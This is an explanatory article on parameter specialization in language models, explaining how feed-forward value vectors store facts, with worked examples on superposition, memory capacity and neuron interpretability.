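# Parameter specialization: whether language models store facts in narrowly specialised feed-forward value vectors

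## Feed-forward layers as key–value memories

Parameter specialization is the degree to which the parameters that matter most for a language model's knowledge of one subject, such as the city of Lyon, matter for that subject and not for others. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns by training on large amounts of text, and they hold whatever it can recall about people, places and events without looking anything up. Developers do not assign each fact a place, so knowledge about a subject could end up in a small dedicated set of parameters or spread over many that other subjects also depend on. In *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 20 openly available models and found more specialization in the more capable ones. They measured it in value vectors, which are components of a model's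 feed-forward layers.

### The running state

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, the model holds a vector, a list of *d* numbers, which at first represents only the token. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine which token is likely to come next. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes each component of the network as responding to certain directions in the residual stream and updating it by adding a vector.

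A transformer layer consists of attention and a feed-forward layer, or multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention carries information between positions. For example, in "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", it can bring information about the tower into the state at the final "of". The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. In the standard design, each layer has 4*d*² attention parameters and 8*d*² feed-forward parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) use these counts in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* to calculate that feed-forward layers contain two-thirds of a model's parameters. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that attention may also hold knowledge, but they measure only the feed-forward part.

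### The layer's output as a weighted sum

A feed-forward layer consists of neurons, also called hidden units. The 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues examined has 4,096 of them per layer and a state of 1,024 numbers. In the original design each neuron *j* has two vectors of weights, both as long as the state: a key vector kⱼ on the input side and a value vector vⱼ on the output side. Given a state x, which the model first rescales to a standard size, the layer computes

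mⱼ = f(x · kⱼ)

M = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ = Σ mⱼvⱼ

The dot product x · kⱼ multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. It is large when the state points in roughly the same direction as the key. The function f is a simple nonlinearity. The classic choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Applying f to the dot product gives the coefficient mⱼ, a single number. The key vector therefore determines when a neuron is active, the coefficient measures how strongly it is active, and the value vector determines what it adds to the state. The key and value vectors stay fixed after training, while the coefficients change with every token.

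The layer's output M then joins the running state along with the output of attention, A:

new state = old state + A + M

Geva and colleagues took the name "key–value memory" from the neural memory, an older type of network with almost the same formula. In a neural memory, a softmax function makes the coefficients add up to one, so a larger coefficient for one entry leaves less for the others. A feed-forward layer has no such constraint, so its coefficients can all be large at once, or nearly all be zero. In Geva and colleagues' model, hundreds of neurons per layer were active on a typical input, so the layer's output was a blend of many values rather than a single record like one returned by a database.

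### Gated layers and negative coefficients

Most of the models in Hong and colleagues' comparison compute the coefficient in a slightly more complicated way. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out layers in which each neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector gⱼ and a linear input vector uⱼ, and multiplies the two responses:

mⱼ = Swish(x · gⱼ) × (x · uⱼ), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

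Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. This version, SwiGLU, predicted missing text slightly better than the ReLU layer with the same number of parameters and amount of computation. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain, attributing it to "divine benevolence". Llama, Qwen and PaLM adopted the design, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Google's Gemma models use a close variant with a different gate function.

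A gated layer needs three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer kept the parameter count the same by cutting the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 in a model with a state of 768 numbers. A gated layer therefore has fewer value vectors than an ungated layer of the same size, and each vector has two keys. Hong and colleagues treat Llama's two input matrices together as the keys and their joint output as the coefficients. The formula M = Σ mⱼvⱼ is unchanged.

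The coefficient is never negative under ReLU, but it can be in a gated layer. If the gate product x · gⱼ is 2 and the input product x · uⱼ is −1.5, Swish(2) is about 1.76 and the coefficient is about −2.64, so the layer subtracts a multiple of the value vector from the state. A negative gate product can also make the coefficient negative, though the effect is weaker, because Swish dips only slightly below zero for negative inputs. For example, a gate product of −1 gives about −0.27, and with an input product of 3 the coefficient is about −0.81.

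Negative coefficients are not rare. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran the open model OLMo-7B over about 20 million tokens and recorded the signs of each neuron's gate and input products. One neuron in the last layer has a value vector that corresponds closely to the word "again". In 67.7% of cases, its gate product was positive and its input product negative, so its coefficient was negative and it pushed the prediction away from "again". In another 17.3%, both products were negative, which made the coefficient positive. The strongest of these cases occurred where "again" was a likely next word, such as after "once".

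The size of a coefficient therefore matters more than its sign when one looks for the neurons involved in a piece of knowledge, so Hong and colleagues use absolute values. The sign on its own is a convention, since reversing both uⱼ and vⱼ does not change the neuron's behaviour. But a single value vector can push the state in two opposite directions, possibly for unrelated reasons, which complicates any count of its functions. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata, who counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, as "neuron poles".

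### Masking a neuron

Because the output is a sum, masking a neuron removes its contribution without affecting anything else in the layer. Masking leaves the weights unchanged and sets the neuron's coefficient to zero, so its value vector adds nothing.

In a toy example, the state consists of two scores, the first for "Rome" as the next word and the second for "Paris". The incoming state is x = (2, 1), so "Rome" has the higher score. The layer has three gated neurons. The example uses ReLU instead of Swish to keep the numbers whole, and omits attention and rescaling.

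| Neuron | Gate vector | Input vector | Gate after ReLU | Input product | Coefficient | Value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | (3, −1) | (−3, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 | (0, 5) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to M = (−1, 5). The new state is (2, 1) + (−1, 5) = (1, 6), and "Paris" now leads by 5.

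With neuron 2 masked, the output is M = (2, 4) and the new state is (4, 5), so "Paris" still wins, but only by 1. With neuron 1 masked instead, the state is (−1, 2) and "Paris" wins by 3. The answer goes back to "Rome" only when both neurons are masked, which leaves the state at (2, 1). A test that counts right answers would show no damage from masking either neuron alone, although each contributes to the answer.

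Neuron 3 has the longest value vector of the three, but masking it changes nothing here because its coefficient is zero. For x = (1, 3), its coefficient would be 8 and it would dominate the output. The effect of masking therefore depends on the input. Hong and colleagues' Parameter Specialization Score uses this dependence: after masking, it compares accuracy on questions about one concept with accuracy on questions about unrelated ones. (They use "concept" to mean a subject with its own Wikipedia article, such as a person, place or event.) In a full model, unlike in this toy example, masking also affects every later layer, which receives the altered state and computes different coefficients from it.

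### Narrow, compact, or one fact each

Hong and colleagues summarise their finding in a sentence that has two halves: in stronger models each concept takes up fewer parameters, and each parameter governs fewer concepts. It is easy to read these as the same thing. They are different claims, and a third one often slips in beside them:

- **Narrowness:** a value vector serves few concepts.
- **Compactness:** a concept uses few value vectors.
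- **One fact per vector:** a value vector holds a single fact.

The table shows three hypothetical layers that store knowledge about four concepts, the Beatles, in different ways. It lists which value vectors each concept uses. A minus sign marks a negative coefficient.

| Concept | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Lennon | a1 to a6 | b1, b2 | c1 to c6 |
| Paul McCartney | a7 to a12 | b1, −b2 | c1 to c6 |
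| George Harrison | a13 to a18 | −b1, b2 | c1 to c6 |
| Ringo Starr | a19 to a24 | −b1, −b2 | c1 to c6 |
| *Concepts per vector* | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| *Vectors per concept* | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| *Content of a vector* | parts of several facts about one man | parts of facts about all four | one fact |
| *Claim that holds* | narrowness | compactness | one fact per vector |

Layer A is narrow because a1 relates only to Lennon. But Lennon takes up six vectors, and each contributes to several facts, including his birth date and his songs. In Layer B, the same two vectors serve all four men, because the four combinations of signs yield four different sums. In Layer C, a vector that holds a single fact can still serve several concepts, because some facts concern more than one. For example, the fact that these four men played together on *The Ed Sullivan Show* in 1964 helps to answer questions about each of them.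 *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes a similar arrangement for coloured shapes, in which one neuron stands for "green" and is active for every green object. The neuron has a clear meaning even though it serves many objects. This differs from superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons.

Narrowness and compactness get mixed up for an arithmetical reason. The number of pairings between concepts and the vectors they use equals the number of concepts times the average number of vectors per concept. It also equals the number of vectors in use times the average number of concepts per vector. For Layer A, 4 × 6 = 24 × 1, and for Layer B, 4 × 2 = 2 × 4. As long as the number of vectors in use stays the same, the two averages must rise and fall together, but one can change without the other when vectors drop out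 of use. From Layer C to Layer B, the number of vectors per concept falls from six to two, so compactness improves, but all four concepts still use each remaining vector, so narrowness does not.

Neuroscientists have long measured the two separately. "Lifetime sparseness" describes how selectively one cell responds across many stimuli, and "population sparseness" describes how few cells respond to one stimulus. *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system* calculates both with the same formula, applied once across odours and once across cells. A stimulus can activate few cells even when the individual cells are not especially selective. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, recorded from awake rats and found that a typical sound drove fewer than 5% of neurons to a high firing rate at any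 instant, although neurons in this brain area respond to a relatively broad range of frequencies.

### Reading, editing and erasing

Which of the claims holds makes a practical difference to anyone who wants to inspect or change what a model knows.

Neurons are easiest to interpret when their value vectors are narrow, because an active neuron then points to a particular subject. Many researchers have doubted that neurons are good units for interpreting a model, and instead train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite the model's activity in more interpretable terms. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons give a description as sparse as the one from sparse autoencoders, which strengthens the case for working with neurons directly.

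Editing is more demanding because correcting Lennon's birth date in Layer A would mean altering vectors that also carry other facts about him, even if those vectors are narrowly specialised. The correction would leave the other facts intact only if each vector held close to one fact. Even when a fact has been located, it may be better to change it by editing other weights. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that editing the weights where researchers have located a behaviour is not always the most effective way to alter it.

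Compactness determines how many vectors must be removed to erase a fact, and narrowness determines how much else is lost with them. Erasing Lennon from Layer B would require removing only two vectors, but would also erase the other three Beatles. Masking whole neurons may also be cruder than necessary. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider et al. (2026) intervened only when a neuron's activation fell within the range associated with the target concept, which damaged other concepts substantially less than masking whole neurons did.

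## Why facts might be concentrated or spread out

Training lowers a language model's prediction error, so storing each subject in its own value vectors is an advantage only if it lowers that error more than other arrangements of the same number of weights would. A model can store far more facts if they share weights, but the facts can then interfere with one another. Most of the theory concerns when the extra capacity outweighs this interference.

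### More directions than dimensions

Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is about John Lennon". In many accounts, each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activity, and a dot product with that direction reads it out. If two features' directions are at right angles, one feature doesn't affect the readout of the other, but a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions that are all at right angles to one another. If the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *d*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks use this extra room. This causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions appear slightly active too.

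For example, five arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane, can represent five features. When feature 1 is active, the dot products with features 1 to 5 are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A ReLU removes the negative values, and subtracting 0.31 beforehand removes the small positive ones. Only feature 1 remains, reduced to 0.69, which slightly longer arrows can correct.

If features 1 and 3 are active together, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the subtraction, only feature 2 remains, even though it was not active. Superposition therefore works well only if features that share space are rarely active at the same time.

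### Which features get their own dimension

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress *n* features into *m* dimensions and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

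Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In this linear version an extra feature never repays its interference. The ReLU changes the balance because it removes negative interference for free whenever a single feature is active.

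With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on S. When the features were always active, the two most important each had their own dimension and the network did not represent the rest. When features were zero 80% of the time, the four most important formed two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% all five formed the pentagon. Rarity helps because, if features occur independently, halving their frequency halves how often each one is useful but cuts how often any two are active together to a quarter.

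Elhage and colleagues also varied the frequency of one feature in the pentagon. When it became more common, the other four moved away and left it more space. When it became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, it vanished from the representation and the other four formed opposite pairs. A rare feature can therefore share space with others or drop out. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) likewise found that toy models represent frequent features better. It also found that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, changes the degree of superposition, so the arrangement depends on training settings as well as the data.

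These first networks have no real neurons, since one could rotate the hidden space without changing anything. Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer makes individual neurons meaningful. Elhage and colleagues did this with ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons:

| Share of inputs in which a feature is active | Neurons with one feature | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | none |
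| 20–50% | 3 | 2, holding three features |
| 15% | 2 | 3, holding five features |
| 12% | 1 | 4, holding six features |
| 5–8% | none | 5, holding eight features |
| 4% or less | none | 5, with a pair of neurons for each feature |

In the middle rows, the same network contains both dedicated and shared neurons. In the 20–50% row, the dedicated neurons represent the three most important features. The last row resembles Layer B in the Beatles example. Its five neurons form ten possible pairs, one for each feature, so each neuron serves four features even though each feature uses only two neurons.

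Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks, and Nick Cammarata disputes that real neurons mix unrelated features to this extent. The toy features are also independent in most of the experiments, whereas facts about one subject tend to come up together. In runs with correlated features, the networks placed features that occur together at right angles where possible, and features that never occur together in opposite directions. This suggests that subjects that never appear in the same text can share space with the least interference, which would work against narrow specialisation. When there wasn't enough space for right angles, the networks placed correlated features side by side or merged them into one, which would favour narrow specialisation.

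### Facts as associations

A second body of theory starts from facts instead of features. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, model a fact as a pair of vectors: e for the question, such as "capital of France", and u for the answer. The matrix u eᵀ turns e into u, and turns any vector at right angles to e into zero. Adding up one such matrix per fact gives an associative memory:

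W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ

Asking for fact *k* then returns

W eₖ = uₖ + Σ (eᵢ · eₖ) uᵢ, summed over all i ≠ k

The first term is the right answer and the sum is crosstalk from every other fact. The network picks the answer with the largest dot product, so crosstalk causes an error only when it gives a wrong answer a larger dot product than the right one. If all the question vectors are at right angles to each other, there is no crosstalk, but a *d* × *d* matrix can then hold only *d* facts. Nichani and colleagues proved that it can hold about *d*² facts, up to logarithmic factors, if the vectors are random.

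The logarithms matter at realistic sizes. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derived the exact limit for the best possible matrix, p log p / d² = 1/2, where *p* is the number of associations. For d = 4,096, the width of Llama-2-7B's state, the limit is about 628,000 associations, roughly 150 times as many as would fit if the vectors had to be at right angles.

For a feed-forward layer with *m* neurons, the limit is about *m* × *d* facts, again up to logarithmic factors. Nichani and colleagues' proof sketch shows what such a layer looks like inside. The key vectors kⱼ are random, and the value vectors are

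vⱼ = (1/m) Σ u_x h(kⱼ · e_x)

where the sum runs over all the facts *x* and h is a fixed polynomial. Every fact adds a little to every value vector. No neuron belongs to any subject, and masking one barely affects any single fact.

Other researchers describe the opposite arrangement, usually because it is easier to analyse. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) gives each word in the vocabulary one neuron, whose key vector detects the word and whose value vector contains the probabilities of what follows it. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses three neurons for every possible pairing of a subject with an answer, so 1,000 subjects and 100 possible answers require 300,000 neurons, regardless of how many pairings are true.

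Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, argue that assigning facts to individual neurons cannot explain how much language models store. They constructed gated layers that hold a number of facts proportional to W / log W, where W is the number of weights, which is the best rate that information theory allows. For evenly spread vectors, the lead of the right answer over its closest rival is at least

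1 − C √(F log F / (md))

where F is the number of facts and C is a constant. The lead shrinks gradually as facts accumulate. It has to stay clearly above zero in a transformer, because attention delivers a slightly noisy question vector. It also shrinks when the vectors are crowded together. Similar subjects would presumably have similar vectors, so telling two minor French towns apart may cost more capacity than telling a town from a composer.

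These proofs show what weights can do, but gradient descent might produce different weights. When Nichani and colleagues trained small feed-forward memories, capacity grew with *m* × *d*, as predicted. A network with one neuron per fact could not achieve that growth.

However, a transformer need not store facts in its feed-forward weights at all. In Nichani and colleagues' one-layer transformers, attention weights could replace much of the feed-forward storage. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports that in small trained transformers, each subject's vector is approximately a sum of vectors for its attributes, such as birthplace and occupation, and the feed-forward layer only selects the requested attribute. The researchers froze the feed-forward layer and gave the subjects suitable new vectors for an entirely new set of facts. The layer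 answered correctly without retraining, so it had not stored the old facts. If large models work this way, some neurons would specialise in a relation, such as "born in", and be used for every subject. But names in real text often span several tokens, so the sum of attributes would have to form in the middle layers, possibly with the help of earlier feed-forward layers.

### How many facts fit in one neuron

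Measurements of capacity show how much facts would have to share value vectors in a full model. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of up to half a billion parameters on invented biographies with randomly chosen attributes, so that nothing could be guessed. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

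In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings of tokens and estimated that they store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes the two studies to give a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

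Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or 352,256 neurons. Each neuron has three vectors of 4,096 weights, or 12,288 weights in total. A 10-bit fact picks out one answer from 1,024 equally likely ones.

| Bits per weight | Source of the figure | Bits per neuron | 10-bit facts per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 appearances | 12,288 | about 1,230 |
| 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 appearances | 24,576 | about 2,460 |
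| 3.6 | Morris and colleagues | about 44,240 | about 4,420 |

Hong and colleagues' unit of analysis is the value vector alone, which has a third of the weights counted here. At 2 bits per weight, it still has room for about 820 facts.

The estimate assumes that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text behaves like much smaller models trained on random data. The larger model probably stores less. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven parts of worthless text for every part of useful text, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when each appeared 100 times in training. Applied to the first row, that would leave about 60 facts per neuron. Gated layers like Llama's also did about 1.3 times worse than ungated ones at the same number of appearances, and feed-forward weights are used for more than storing facts. However, real facts have regularities that save space.

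The estimate also divides capacity evenly over all weights, so it doesn't show where the facts are stored. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits per parameter after each fact had appeared 1,000 times, even with all feed-forward layers removed. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorise a given number of random facts, and found that its width grew only with the logarithm of that number. A model with 4,617 weights outside its embedding table could memorise 49,920 facts, carrying about 700,000 bits. Those weights would have had to hold about 150 bits each, far more than a weight can hold, so most of the information must have been in the embedding table, which had 99% of the parameters. Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter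 on their larger datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

Even allowing generously for all this, storing one fact per neuron is far too wasteful for a model near capacity. A ten-bit fact would take up 0.04% of what a neuron's weights could hold at 2 bits per weight. At one fact per neuron, Llama-2-7B could store 352,256 facts in its feed-forward layers, whose weights could hold about 870 million.

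Strict narrowness, with one subject per value vector, is also impossible in a full model unless each subject carries a lot of information. Each person in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies carries 47.6 bits besides the name, so filling one neuron would take more than 500 such people. A simple count leads to a similar conclusion without assumptions about bits. If a model knows a million subjects and each uses ten value vectors, the average vector is used for at least 28 subjects.

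Those 28 could still be related. A full model can group French cities in one set of vectors and jazz musicians in another, and related facts may take up less space together. Basareh and colleagues found that facts with logical structure, such as sibling relations that hold in both directions, fit into narrower models than random facts do. A vector shared by 28 French cities could still count as specialised in Hong and colleagues' test, because they compare each concept with unrelated ones.

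## What individual neurons and value vectors encode

If the average value vector is used for dozens of subjects, it matters whether those subjects have anything in common. Researchers have tried to find out by examining neurons one at a time. They can collect the texts that activate a neuron most, or work out which words its value vector makes more likely. Recent studies find a recognisable theme in most neurons, although researchers disagree about what counts as one theme.

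### Projecting a value vector onto the vocabulary

A value vector is as long as the running state. The model's final matrix, E, turns a state into one score per token, so it can also turn a single value vector into scores. Geva and colleagues used this to read each value vector as a prediction:

p = softmax(vE)

The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results add up to one. They are the probabilities the model would give if its final state were v alone.

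Suppose the state has two numbers and the vocabulary has three words, whose columns in E are (2, 1) for "Paris", (1, 2) for "Lyon" and (−1, 0) for "jazz". The value vector v = (1, 0.5) gives these words scores of 2.5, 2 and −1, which become probabilities of 61%, 37% and 2%. A researcher would probably label v "French cities". A coefficient of 2 raises "Paris" to 73% but leaves the order of the words unchanged. A coefficient of −1 reverses the order, giving "jazz" 93%. In gated layers, where coefficients can be negative, researchers therefore need to read both v and −v.

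The projection is least reliable in early layers. Training fits E to the last layer's output, and a vector from an early layer passes through many more steps before it gets there. The vector may never favour a word directly and may mainly activate another neuron several layers later, in which case the list of words has little to do with what the early neuron does. Geva and colleagues themselves called it naive to assume that all layers share one space.

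A newer method from Anthropic, the J-lens, tries to correct for this. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, it nudges the state at a given layer, records how the final layer's state moves in response, and averages over many positions and prompts. The resulting matrix J describes the layer's typical influence on the output, so one can project Jv instead of v. This may not always help. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the J-lens with plain projection on two small models, and the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in one model and at 22 of 23 in the other.

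### Readable neurons and blended outputs

In 2020 Geva and colleagues studied both what activates individual neurons and which output tokens their value vectors promote. They used a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, small by current standards, trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They sampled ten neurons from each layer, 160 in all, and computed each neuron's coefficient at every position in every training sentence. For each neuron, graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 texts with the highest coefficients.

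The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. In the first nine layers, most patterns were shallow, such as texts ending in the same word. From layer 10 on, more of them concerned meaning. For example, one neuron in the last layer was most active on texts about television shows.

Patterns are hard to count. For one neuron in layer 5, most of the 25 texts ended in "press", including "The player is able to press", "At the post-match press" and a sentence about a wrestling move called the Gorilla press. The annotator recorded two patterns, one for the word and one for news and the press. Another annotator could have counted one (the word "press") or three (pushing, journalism and wrestling). Only one person annotated each neuron, so the average of 3.6 depends on individual judgements like this.

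Geva and colleagues then checked whether each neuron's output matches its input by comparing the top word of its projected value vector with the word that followed the single text on which the neuron was most active. The two words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and from layer 11 the agreement rose to only 3.5%. A random choice from the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would match 0.0004% of the time, but this is a weak baseline, since always guessing a common word such as "the" would do far better. The test is also very strict, because a neuron for television shows has many plausible next words and only one of them counts.

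For some neurons, the value vector's top word was often the next word in the texts that activated the neuron most. One value vector in layer 15 had "part" as its top word, and 92% of the 50 texts that most activated its neuron continued with "part", as in "owing in large part". Of the 100 value vectors with the most confident predictions, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the 50 texts that most activated the neuron continued with the predicted word.

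The picture changes when one looks at a whole layer, whose output blends hundreds of value vectors. On 4,000 new texts, the top word of the layer's output differed from the top word of every single value vector in it in at least about 68% of cases. Part of this is arithmetic, since a layer's 4,096 vectors can have at most 4,096 different top words, or 1.5% of the vocabulary. But a blend can also produce a new top word even when each part of it has a clear meaning, as in this invented example of two neurons with coefficients of 1:

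| | Lyon | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron for French cities | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron for capital cities | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Both neurons are easy to read, but neither has "Paris" as its top word. The answer to "What is the capital of France?" appears only when their outputs are added together. Individual neurons can therefore be readable even when the answer is spread across them, so a high share of readable neurons is weak evidence about whether facts are stored in single neurons.

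In the exceptional cases where at least one value vector shared the layer's top word, Geva and colleagues found that the word was a very common one, such as "the" or "of", 60% of the time, and that the text was shorter than five tokens 43% of the time. They suggest that single neurons may store very frequent patterns. Most facts about people and places are much rarer than these patterns.

Blending continues from layer to layer. In most cases, adding a layer's output to the running state left the state's top word unchanged. When the top word did change, the new one was rarely the word ranked highest in the layer's output. It was usually a third word, as with "Paris" in the table.

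### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoders

Most researchers moved from studying neurons to studying directions in a model's activity, despite Geva and colleagues' results. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) attributes this shift to repeated findings of polysemantic neurons, which have several apparently unrelated meanings. Anthropic (2023), for example, described one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition.

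The most common tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder. It is a small network that researchers train separately to copy a model's activity, for instance the output x of a feed-forward layer, by way of a long list of features:

a = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = aW₂ + b₂

The autoencoder is trained to make the copy x̂ close to x while keeping most of the numbers in a at zero. Each row of W₂ is then the direction of one feature, and the copy is a weighted sum of the directions of the few active features. A related tool, the transcoder, is trained to predict the layer's output from its input.

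A feed-forward layer already computes a weighted sum of fixed vectors, so one can ask whether the artificial sum is any easier to read than the original. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two on five language models with SAEBench, a set of automatic tests for autoencoder features. One of the tests uses the activations to train a simple classifier for a property such as sentiment, and measures its accuracy on new texts. Another measures how much of the variation in the layer's output the features reproduce. These are the results for a middle layer of two models:

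| Unit of analysis | Classifier accuracy, Gemma-2-2B | Classifier accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Variation reproduced, Gemma-2-2B | Variation reproduced, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.846 | 0.879 | 70% | 59% |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten most active neurons only | 0.768 | 0.832 | 16% | 24% |
| Untrained model | 0.798 | 0.837 | 100% | 100% |

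The autoencoders' advantage is tiny compared with the scores' standard deviations of about 0.1 to 0.16. Neurons did slightly better on a test of redundancy, which counts how many features it takes to cover one simple concept, such as words starting with "S". When Ye and colleagues examined features by hand, they found recognisable concepts about as easily among neurons as among autoencoder features. They also found that most transcoder features had no close counterpart among the layer's neurons, so these tools may add features of their own.

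In the last row of the table, classifiers based on the activity of an untrained model with random weights were nearly as accurate as those based on a trained model. The classifier test therefore supports the claim that neurons are about as good as autoencoder features, but it is weak evidence that either is good. The third row is more relevant to how facts are stored. The ten most active neurons at each position reproduced only 16% or 24% of the variation in a layer's output, which suggests that most of the output does not come from a handful of neurons.

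Arora and colleagues used a more demanding test, which measured how neurons affect the model's answers. They searched for circuits, small sets of components that suffice for a particular task. Circuits made of neurons were as small as circuits made of autoencoder features and reproduced the full model's behaviour equally well. About 100 neurons were enough for subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

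Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders, possibly because of how researchers chose neurons. Masking every neuron to test it would take too long, so researchers estimate each one's contribution with an attribution method. jeybird248's *Literature Review* of the paper credits a more precise method, RelP, with removing autoencoders' advantage. However, grammatical agreement applies to nearly every sentence, so a compact circuit for it does not mean that an individual fact, such as a minor composer's birthplace, has one too.

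### Counting neurons with one meaning

In October 2026 Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that disputes most of the evidence for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped establish the view the essay rejects.

The best-known example came from InceptionV1, an image model in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a pointed shape. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

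Cammarata's essay attributes most remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related uses one after another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These uses might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron. thezvi quotes another example from the essay, in which a neuron in a large language model was active on "pr", on apparently random strings of characters and on some Bengali text. The strings turned out to be encoded web addresses, and both they and the Bengali contained words with "pr".

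Cammarata supports the argument with two audits. The first covered a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and about 70% of the sample had one main meaning. The second covered Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, and counted neuron poles instead of whole neurons. About 90% of the poles had one main function, often with minor related ones, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

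These figures rest on different criteria from those of Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI, which found only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In that project, a language model wrote the explanations. *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit* describes an earlier study in which people quickly found a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in ordinary models, and for 60% in models with a different activation function.

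| Study | Model | Criterion | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | automatic explanation, most generous measure | 1.7% of neurons |
| Anthropic, SoLU | ordinary transformers | a person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35% of neurons |
| Anthropic, SoLU | transformers with SoLU | a person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 60% of neurons |
| Cammarata | GPT-2 XL | one main meaning | about 70% of neurons |
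| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | one main job | about 90% of poles |

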